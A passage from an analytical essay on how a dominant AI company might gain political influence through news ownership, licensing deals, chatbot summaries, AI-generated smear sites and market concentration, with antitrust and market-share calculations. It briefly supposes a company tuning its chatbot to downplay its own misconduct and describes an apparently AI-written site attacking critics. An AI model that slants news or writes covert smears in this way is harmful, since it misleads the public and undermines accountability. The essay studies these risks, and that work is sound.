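In the simplest form of the model, one honest outlet is enough to inform every voter, so the model overstates the protection that a large number of outlets provides. Real outlets reach very different numbers of people. Montesinos did not bother to bribe *El Comercio*, a respected newspaper, because it printed only 80,000 copies. He could ignore the paper for years, although doing so was a mistake because it owned Channel N.

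Outlets also differ in how well they can investigate. In a version of Besley and Prat's model where outlets choose how much to spend on reporting, a few good ones emerge alongside many weak ones, and the government bribes only the good ones. The number of American news websites therefore matters less than the number of newsrooms that can afford a long investigation.

A dominant AI company could offer news outlets more money to hide a story than most governments could. If it earned $33 billion a year, a law that took 5% of its profit would cost it $1.65 billion. It could pay 165 outlets $10 million each to hide a story that might lead to such a law before the bribes cost more than the law would. But it could hardly make that many offers in secret, since any editor who refused could publish the offer. The risk of exposure probably protects a varied press from such a rich company better than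 the cost of the bribes does.

### Technology fortunes and news companies

On 6 October 2026, two major American news networks, CBS and CNN, came under the same owner. Paramount, which already owned CBS, bought CNN's parent company, Warner Bros. Discovery, and renamed itself Skydance. The price was $81 billion, or nearly $111 billion with debt (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Paramount completes its takeover of Warner Bros to become one Hollywood giant*). Skydance is run by David Ellison, whose father, Oracle co-founder and Trump ally Larry Ellison, agreed to guarantee billions of dollars of the financing (Fischer, 2026, *Paramount closes historic $110B deal for Warner Bros. Discovery to create Skydance*).

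The Ellisons needed the government's permission for the deal. State investment funds from the Middle East were putting in billions, and the Federal Communications Commission let Paramount exceed the limit on foreign ownership of broadcasters. Brendan Carr, a Trump ally, leads the commission, and since *Slaughter* the president can probably fire any of its members.

A dozen Democratic state attorneys general sued to block the takeover in the summer and settled in September. They said their case was about competition in film and cable television, but at least one later admitted wanting the company to sell both CBS and CNN. Paramount instead promised an independent editorial board for the two news operations (MediaPost's *States Settle With Paramount Over Warner Bros. Merger*, 2026). Zhang objects that the company's own directors will choose the board's members (*Democratic states cave on Paramount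 merger lawsuit in win for billionaire owners*, 2026). This is a serious weakness, because the owner side's appointees are unlikely to stand up to the owner for long.

Skydance also owes $87.5 billion, according to an estimate Fischer cites, and the interest on some of its new borrowing is nearly 9% a year. Debt like this makes it riskier for an owner to anger advertisers or regulators. None of this shows that the Ellisons have changed the news to suit Oracle or the president, and they have owned CNN for only two months.

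In October 2024 the Washington Post stopped endorsing presidential candidates, a decision widely blamed on its owner, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos. More than 300,000 people, over 12% of the paper's digital subscribers, cancelled their subscriptions in the next 11 days, according to NPR figures (Brown, *NPR says more than 300,000 Washington Post subscribers cancelled*, 2026). The Post later appointed Adam O'Neal as opinion editor to bring its opinion pages into line with Bezos's belief in free markets. O'Neal resigned abruptly in the summer of 2026 (Raw Story, *Washington Post rocked as opinions editor abruptly hits the exits*, 2026).

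Readers had punished the paper, but Bezos could afford the losses. The Post lost money for four years, according to *Washington Post 'on track to break even' after four years of losses* (Tobitt, 2026). A remark quoted in *The Washington Post nears breakeven* (Deck, 2026) put the total at "hundreds and hundreds of millions of dollars". Amazon has far more to gain or lose from the government than the Post could earn from its readers. Yet Bezos's changes to the opinion pages did not stop the paper's reporters from investigating the president, including his administration's compliance with court orders.

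If Levitsky is right that Bezos and Paramount both gave way to Trump, news outlets owned by people with technology fortunes have so far given the president more influence over the news than they have given their owners over him. A dominant AI company that bought a television network would have the same problem. A company worth $1 trillion could buy one as large as Warner for about 8% of its value, but it would need regulators to approve the purchase. If it already had the president's support, approval would be easy, and both would gain from friendly coverage.

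The First Amendment gives limited help here. Besley and Prat point out that Russia's 1993 constitution also guarantees a free press and forbids censorship. Yet by the early 2000s, state-controlled companies owned all the national broadcasters, and a few rich men vulnerable to political pressure owned most of the national newspapers. American judges enforce their constitution much more seriously, as Anthropic's victory before Judge Lin showed. But the First Amendment restrains the government, and an owner who tells editors to drop a story does not violate it.

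### Licensing deals and chatbots

An AI company can also influence news organisations by paying to use their articles. In November 2026 the Post's executive editor, Matt Murray, announced that the paper would join SPUR, a group of publishers writing shared standards for how AI systems use journalism. Minutes earlier he had defended the paper's own agreement with a technology company, according to an item in Patrick White (2026), *Washington Post Joins Spur and Nears Breakeven*. According to the item's headline, he said that separate deals "have not helped the industry".

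Licensing fees could make a newspaper depend on an AI company that its reporters ought to investigate. If a paper that was just breaking even got 10% of its income from one such company, it would start losing money as soon as it lost the contract. The company would not need to make threats, because the editors would already know the risk. Shared standards that covered payment would reduce this danger by making it harder for a company to punish one paper with worse terms.

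Chatbots could let an AI company influence the news people receive without any newspaper's cooperation. When someone asks a chatbot about recent events, a search system selects articles, and the model selects facts from them and summarises them. A company could adjust either step so that stories about its misconduct appeared less often or sounded less serious. The model could also become biased unintentionally, for example if it was trained too heavily on the company's own announcements.

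A chatbot that left out damaging stories would get around the protection that many independent outlets provide in Besley and Prat's model. Even if ten newspapers published such a story, people who got their news from one chatbot might not see it. As with safety tests, the remaining protection would be a competitor's model, and fewer people would use one if a single company were far ahead.

Chatbots are also much worse than television at showing people what others know. Everyone watching a broadcast can assume that millions of others have seen it. Chatbot users get separate answers in private, so even accurate answers do less to help them act together. Bias in those answers is harder to notice too. Any Montanan could buy one of Anaconda's newspapers and see what it had left out, but nobody can read everyone's conversations with a chatbot.

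Researchers could still test for this kind of bias by asking several companies' models the same questions about each company's scandals and comparing which facts each model left out. They would have to ask each question many times, because the answers vary, and repeat the test whenever a company updated its model.

### An AI-generated news site

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, got an email about a Tennessee AI bill from Michael Chen, a supposed reporter for the news site The Wire by Acutus. Chen would interview him only in writing and had already chosen a headline. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog that investigates AI companies, looked into the site and concluded that Chen was almost certainly software (Johnston 2026, *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*).

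The site had published 94 articles in less than four months without naming any writers or editors. A program that detects AI writing classified 69% of the articles as entirely AI-generated and only three as human work. The site's public code was stronger evidence of AI writing, because it contained a button for generating a draft and settings for an "AI interviewer". An automated reviewer had marked 42 articles as needing revision, and the site published them anyway.

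Some of the articles attacked critics of the AI industry. One was about John Sherman, an AI safety campaigner who had said on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks. The site listed the clients of his video business and said it had asked them whether they would keep working with him. Peru's tabloids had smeared journalists in a similar way. Montesinos paid one tabloid $3,000 to $4,000 for each front-page headline, and AI can now write such articles for almost nothing.

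Johnston suspected that Leading the Future was using the site Acutus, but his original evidence was indirect, and Futurism's *Pressing Matter* called it "not a smoking gun". The president of a Republican public relations firm had promoted Acutus articles online. The firm's clients included Targeted Victory, a consulting company whose chief executive co-founded Leading the Future.

Leading the Future then confirmed part of the link. According to the newsletter Obsolete, the group said that an outside vendor had used the site without the group's knowledge and that it had stopped working with the vendor. OpenAI has denied giving money or other support to Leading the Future, which Brockman funded in a personal capacity. Barnett cites the case as an example of an AI company "apparently funding" such a site, but he relies on Johnston's article and so does not independently confirm the claim.

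The public evidence therefore shows that a contractor for an AI super PAC used Acutus, but not that OpenAI paid for the site. The site also seems to have had many purposes. Only about 15% of its articles concerned AI, and others favoured drug companies, crypto firms and Republican Senate candidates.

The site had almost no readers and published nothing new after Johnston's article, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026). But its owners had set it up partly for AI systems to read, with permissions for the programs that collect web pages for those systems. If chatbots used its articles as sources, the site could still influence what people learned. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tracks more than 3,700 AI-generated spam news sites, up from 277 in June 2023. Besley and Prat's model assumes that nobody can make up news, so it doesn't account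 for fabricated stories competing with honest reporting.

### What reporters found out about AI money

Reporters uncovered a good deal about the AI industry's political spending in 2026, including the two Delaware companies that handled most of Leading the Future's money. They looked at both sides of the industry. Politico, for example, published the draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers.

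A marketing agency working for Build American AI, the nonprofit tied to Leading the Future, offered the journalist Taylor Lorenz money to warn her followers about Chinese AI. She instead wrote about the campaign in WIRED, reporting that agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video. Lorenz and Johnston later linked the same nonprofit to two accounts on X, one that mocked people who fear AI and another that posed as an extreme opponent of AI and used violent language.

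Obsolete also describes a text message in which the nonprofit's director called OpenAI a funder, which OpenAI denied. Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy in Washington, says congressional staff routinely treat Leading the Future's wishes as OpenAI's. If so, OpenAI may gain some of the influence that the super PAC buys without being held responsible for its methods.

Much of this reporting came from newsletters and a small watchdog, not from news companies owned by people who made their fortunes in technology. Their small audiences matter less when bigger outlets repeat what they find, as Peru's main channels eventually did with Channel N's tape. Several of these writers openly want stricter rules for AI, so their conclusions are worth checking against the documents they publish. Johnston's case was fairly easy to check because anyone could view the site's code.

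Exposure also had some effect, since Leading the Future dropped its vendor. Reporters have a harder time tracing money that the law does not require anyone to disclose, such as most of what Public First raised.

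## Competition among technology companies

No AI company is dominant in December 2026. Anthropic leads on several measures, but OpenAI is close behind and Google is only a little further back. Many of the obstacles to informal rule depend on this competition. The Pentagon could replace Claude, and evaluators can check one company's safety claims against another's, only because several companies have models of similar quality.

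### The leading companies in late 2026

The lead in model quality changes every few weeks. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models and combines the results into an index, introduced the current version of its index on 27 October. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57, and Google's best model had 50. Google's next model scored 60 and led until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, 2026) gives Fable 5.2's score as 65. By 17 November, OpenAI was back in second place with GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored five points more than its predecessor (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

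Different models lead on other tests. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of commercially valuable work such as chip design and finance, but reports that it is poor at software engineering.

Anthropic has more revenue than OpenAI. Its revenue was running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October 2026, according to a regulatory filing covered in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion, according to Mills (2026) in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. Part of the gap is due to accounting, because Anthropic counts sales through its partners in full, as an earlier $70 billion figure for OpenAI did. Anthropic's lead is recent. It began 2025 with revenue of about $1 billion a year, and *An update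 on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes how it overtook OpenAI, which had been much larger.

It is hard to say whether Anthropic or OpenAI is worth more. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put Anthropic at about $1.2 trillion and OpenAI, which is still private, at $1.25 trillion on 26 November. Anthropic's shares have swung widely since they began trading on 19 November. The Associated Press valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day. Fortune reported that by 4 December the shares were about 45% above their offer price, which would value the company at more than $2 trillion by the Associated Press's method.

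Google is harder to compare because its parent, Alphabet, makes most of its money from advertising. Alphabet's revenue passed $400 billion in 2025, so it can afford to sell AI at a loss for years.

Ramp, a company that handles business payments, tracks which AI companies its American customers pay. In October 44.8% of them paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid Musk's SpaceX, according to Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. Only 56.8% paid for any AI at all, so many must have paid both leaders:

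44.8% + 40.6% − 56.8% = 28.6%

At least 28.6% of Ramp's customers, or half of those that pay for AI, already have a second AI supplier. Ramp counts any payment during the month, so one cheap subscription counts as much as a large contract (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). The figure is still good evidence that customers have a substitute.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

Customers could also turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured each model's lag by finding when a closed model on public sale first matched its score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days.

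Open models' lag behind closed ones depends on the task. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag on cybersecurity. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in October to rely mostly on private tests, the gap between open and closed models widened from 3 points to 12, perhaps because developers had tuned open models to the public tests. Raschka adds that the leading companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they did not release.

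For the federal government the American figure matters more, because officials would hesitate to put a Chinese model at the centre of military work.

### Measuring concentration

Economists often use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares, to measure how concentrated a market is. With shares in per cent, a monopoly scores 10,000 (100²), and a market of a hundred equal companies scores 100. Squaring gives large companies extra weight. Under merger guidelines that the Justice Department and the FTC published in 2023, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

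The best available shares come from Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), which estimates what businesses spend on direct access to models for use in their own software. Anthropic has 55%, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%:

55² + 31² + 9² = 3,025 + 961 + 81 = 4,067

The remaining 5% adds at most 25 points. The same calculation for a year earlier, and for three hypothetical cases, gives:

| Case | Largest shares | Index |
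| --- | --- | --- |
| A year earlier | 40%, 27%, 21% | 2,770 |
| September 2026 | 55%, 31%, 9% | 4,067 |
| Google buys Anthropic | 64%, 31% | 5,057 |
| Anthropic buys OpenAI | 86%, 9% | 7,477 |
| One company runs away with the market | 90% | 8,100 |

The market was already highly concentrated in 2025 and has become much more so. Its score on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration, is now between 3,333, the score for three equal companies, and 5,000, the score for two.

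Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic, which is a reason for caution about the firm's estimate of Anthropic's share. The estimates draw on a survey of nearly 400 American business decision-makers, according to a Chinese news report, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元* (岳, 2026). They leave out chatbot subscriptions and Google's use of AI in its own products.

A more basic problem is that the index measures how customers divide their spending, not whether they could switch suppliers. Claude was the only advanced model on the Pentagon's classified systems in early 2026, so the index there would have been 10,000, yet the Pentagon replaced Claude in about seven months. The index could also miss the dominance of a company that built a far better model and kept it for its own use, because market shares would not change.

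Falling prices suggest that competition is still strong. Kharazian found that the average price of using AI models fell 21% in a month. Some of that drop reflects lower running costs, but a company without serious rivals would have little reason to pass the savings on.

### How market power becomes political power

The economist Luigi Zingales argues that market concentration is a problem for government as well as for prices. *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (Zingales, 2017) describes a "Medici vicious circle", named after the banking family that ruled Florence, in which money buys political power, which is then used to make more money.

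Market power makes a company better at gaining influence. A company with market power can promise officials good jobs years from now, and they will believe it because they expect the company to still exist. Zingales notes that during the 2008 financial crisis, such a promise from Citigroup was worth little because people doubted the bank would survive, while one from JPMorgan was worth a lot. A company with market power also needs influence more, since politicians could tax its profits, cap its prices or break it up. If it then uses its influence to keep competitors out, its market power grows, which further increases both its ability to gain influence and its need for it.

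His most extreme case is the East India Company. In 1600 the English Crown gave it a 15-year trading monopoly, and the company kept part of that monopoly until 1833. When Parliament let in a competitor, some of the company's shareholders bought enough of the competitor to force a merger. The company then lent the Treasury £3.2 million in return for a renewed monopoly. By 1764 it was in effect ruling Bengal.

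But the East India Company ruled Bengal, not Britain, and Parliament eventually took its monopoly away. The Southern Pacific railroad was likewise much stronger in California than in Washington. Zingales thinks the United States long escaped the circle in which wealth brings political power and power brings more wealth, partly because the country was too big for a few producers to control its government, but he believes this protection has gone.

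His modern American evidence is weaker. The FTC dropped an antitrust case against Google despite a critical report from its own staff, and Google employees and associates visited the White House 427 times between January 2009 and October 2015. The visits do not show why the commissioners voted as they did, and the federal government later sued Google twice and won both cases.

AIER, a free-market research institute, objects that Zingales overlooks the possibility of government controlling companies. The objection is a little unfair, because he wants neither side to dominate the other and warns that a state that is too strong will seize what companies earn. But it fits the American record since 2025 better than his vicious circle, in which companies use money to gain political power and use that power to make more money. Anthropic passed OpenAI in business spending and revenue, and in the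 same period the president banned it from federal agencies and the Commerce Department briefly took its models offline. Its success seems to have increased its need for political protection faster than its ability to get it. The circle could still develop around a company that customers and officials could not replace.

### How rivals obstruct each other

Competition among AI companies makes it harder for any one of them to dominate politics. People linked to the companies fund opposing super PAC networks, and when the government falls out with one supplier, others are ready to take its place.

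Technology companies and their owners also sue competitors. Musk helped to found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2024, when he owned a competitor, xAI, he sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose. A jury rejected the $150 billion lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). A month later, xAI lost its own case against OpenAI, which it had accused of stealing trade secrets through a former xAI engineer. Judge Rita Lin found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced the engineer to take them (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI*, 2026). She did not allow xAI to amend its complaint (Law360, *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*).

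Neither lawsuit weakened OpenAI much, but Musk's revealed information the public would not otherwise have had. His lawyers obtained private diary entries in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, considered turning the nonprofit into a business. Few journalists or watchdogs could have afforded years of litigation to get them.

A successful lawsuit could have hurt competition, because a $150 billion judgment might have crippled OpenAI and left customers with fewer good alternatives. Musk had a financial interest in that result.

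Rivals can also expose each other's technical faults. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published tests of each other's models. Anthropic reported that some OpenAI models were too willing to help with dangerous requests, and OpenAI reported that Claude models refused to answer many factual questions. Such tests are a useful check because few outsiders have the skill or computing power to run them well, but companies have little reason to expose practices that they also follow.

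### Where the companies act together

The companies share some policy goals. All of them need electricity, and in 2025 Anthropic asked the federal government to help add 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027. OpenAI later called for 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year nationwide. Faster permitting for power lines would help every developer.

The companies also share an interest in copyright law. OpenAI and Google both asked the White House in 2025 to protect their freedom to train models on copyrighted work, and a court victory for one developer tends to help the others. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a case that programmers had brought against OpenAI and Microsoft over their code. The decision rested on how the programmers had presented their claim, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, so it settled little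 about copyright. xAI is challenging California's training data law, and Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the company lost the first round. If xAI wins on appeal, its competitors will benefit without having paid for the case.

AI companies only partly agree on whether federal law should preempt state AI laws. A single set of national rules would save every developer money, but Anthropic opposed the proposed 2025 moratorium on state laws, while OpenAI's and Meta's leaders favoured federal law over state rules.

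The companies also own parts of each other. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) notes that Amazon and Alphabet have billions of dollars at stake in Anthropic. Both also sell competing models. Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI and also agreed in November 2025 to invest in Anthropic. An investor in a competitor has less reason to expose it or drive it out of business.

An industry that acts together can capture a policy area, and the public may be no better off than if one company had done it. But companies can jointly pursue only what they agree on. AI companies might agree on power lines and copyright and still fight over defence contracts, export controls, and which officials should regulate them. If one company ruled, it would have no opponent of comparable wealth on those issues.

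A united industry would, however, be harder for the president to punish than any single company. He could punish Anthropic because he could buy from OpenAI, Google and xAI. If all four refused the same request, he could not get a leading model elsewhere. Many people would welcome a joint refusal to help with mass surveillance of Americans, but the companies could also refuse together to oppose a tax.

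### What could end the rivalry

The most discussed way for one company to pull far ahead is to have AI do its AI research. A better model would speed up work on the next one, so a small lead could grow quickly.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened the group's estimates of how long advanced AI will take to arrive. All its contributors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

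Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The laboratory credited its latest gains to more computing power and investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in those gains, according to The News International.

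DeepMind's report is stronger evidence about the recent past because the company was measuring its own work, while the forecast is a judgement about what comes next. Both could be right, since a runaway lead would begin with AI speeding up research at one company but not yet at Google.

A faster pace would make the same lag in months more serious. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the length of the tasks closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, and that open models are about 4.4 months behind. The closed models can therefore handle tasks 1.74 times as long:

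2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

If the doubling time fell to one month and the lag stayed the same, they could handle tasks about 21 times as long:

2^4.4 ≈ 21

Customers who can now make do with the second-best model might then find it inadequate. Competitors might close the gap by hiring the leader's researchers or learning from its published models. The leader could respond by keeping its best models private.

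A company might also become dominant by controlling chips and electricity. Anthropic has committed to spending $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing, according to EconoTimes. About half is due by the end of 2030. Capacity that one company reserves for years is unavailable to others. But Parekh puts OpenAI's commitments at $750 billion, and Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX have huge data centres of their own. Anthropic's commitments could also weaken it, because they equal about 11 years of its current revenue. The cloud companies and chipmakers that supply AI developers would also lose by helping one developer dominate, because they would then have a single powerful customer.

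A merger could immediately make one company dominant. Federal law forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and companies must report large ones in advance and wait, usually 30 days, while officials decide whether to investigate. Anthropic's purchase of OpenAI would add about 3,400 points to the index of market concentration. Under the 2023 federal merger guidelines, a merger that adds more than 100 points in a highly concentrated market is presumed illegal. A friendly president could still tell the Justice Department not to sue, which would leave the case to the states and to competitors.

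Some companies have gained most of the benefits of a merger without formally merging. Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI company Inflection in 2024 and paid to license its technology. Google made a similar deal with the coding company Windsurf in 2025.

The government could also decide which company dominates. If it gave one company sole access to classified data, or used security powers to exclude its competitors, the others would fall behind in government work, however good their models were. Trump's June 2026 order to use several suppliers guards against this, but he or a later president could withdraw it.

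Safety agreements between companies could either weaken or protect the leading company, depending on their terms. Suppose the leader's model scores 100 on a measure of ability and the next scores 80. A fixed ceiling of 110 would let the second company nearly catch up while the first had to wait. A rule that let each company improve by 10% a year would keep the leader 25% ahead for as long as the rule lasted. Companies that meet regularly to discuss safety limits could also start coordinating on prices or lobbying. Antitrust law forbids competitors to fix prices or divide markets, so a company might want the government's approval before it signed an agreement to slow down. That would give officials a chance to insist on terms that do not preserve the leader's advantage.

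### What antitrust law has achieved

In October 2020 the Justice Department sued Google over its search engine. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally protected a monopoly, partly by paying Apple and others billions of dollars a year to make its search engine the default. A year later he banned exclusive deals, including deals for Google's AI app, Gemini, and ordered the company to share some search data with competitors, but he refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. Both sides appealed in early 2026. In a separate case, another judge ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised two markets in advertising technology.

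The FTC sued Meta in December 2020 to undo its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. Judge James Boasberg ruled in November 2025 that the agency had not proved that Meta still had a monopoly, because people now spent so much time on TikTok and YouTube. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

Both the search case and the Meta case began under Trump and continued under Biden and after Trump returned, so antitrust enforcement can survive a change of president. But each case took about five years to get through the trial court, and Anthropic's revenue grew about eightyfold in less than two years. New competition also persuaded both judges to be cautious, and Judge Mehta cited AI chatbots as a new threat to Google's search engine. A judge today would probably cite competition from OpenAI and Google as a reason to leave Anthropic alone.

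American antitrust law does not forbid a monopoly that a company wins by having a better product. The government would have to show that the company excluded competitors unfairly or grew through an illegal merger. An AI company that became dominant because its models improved faster than its competitors' could be within the law, and Congress would then have to pass a new law to limit its dominance.
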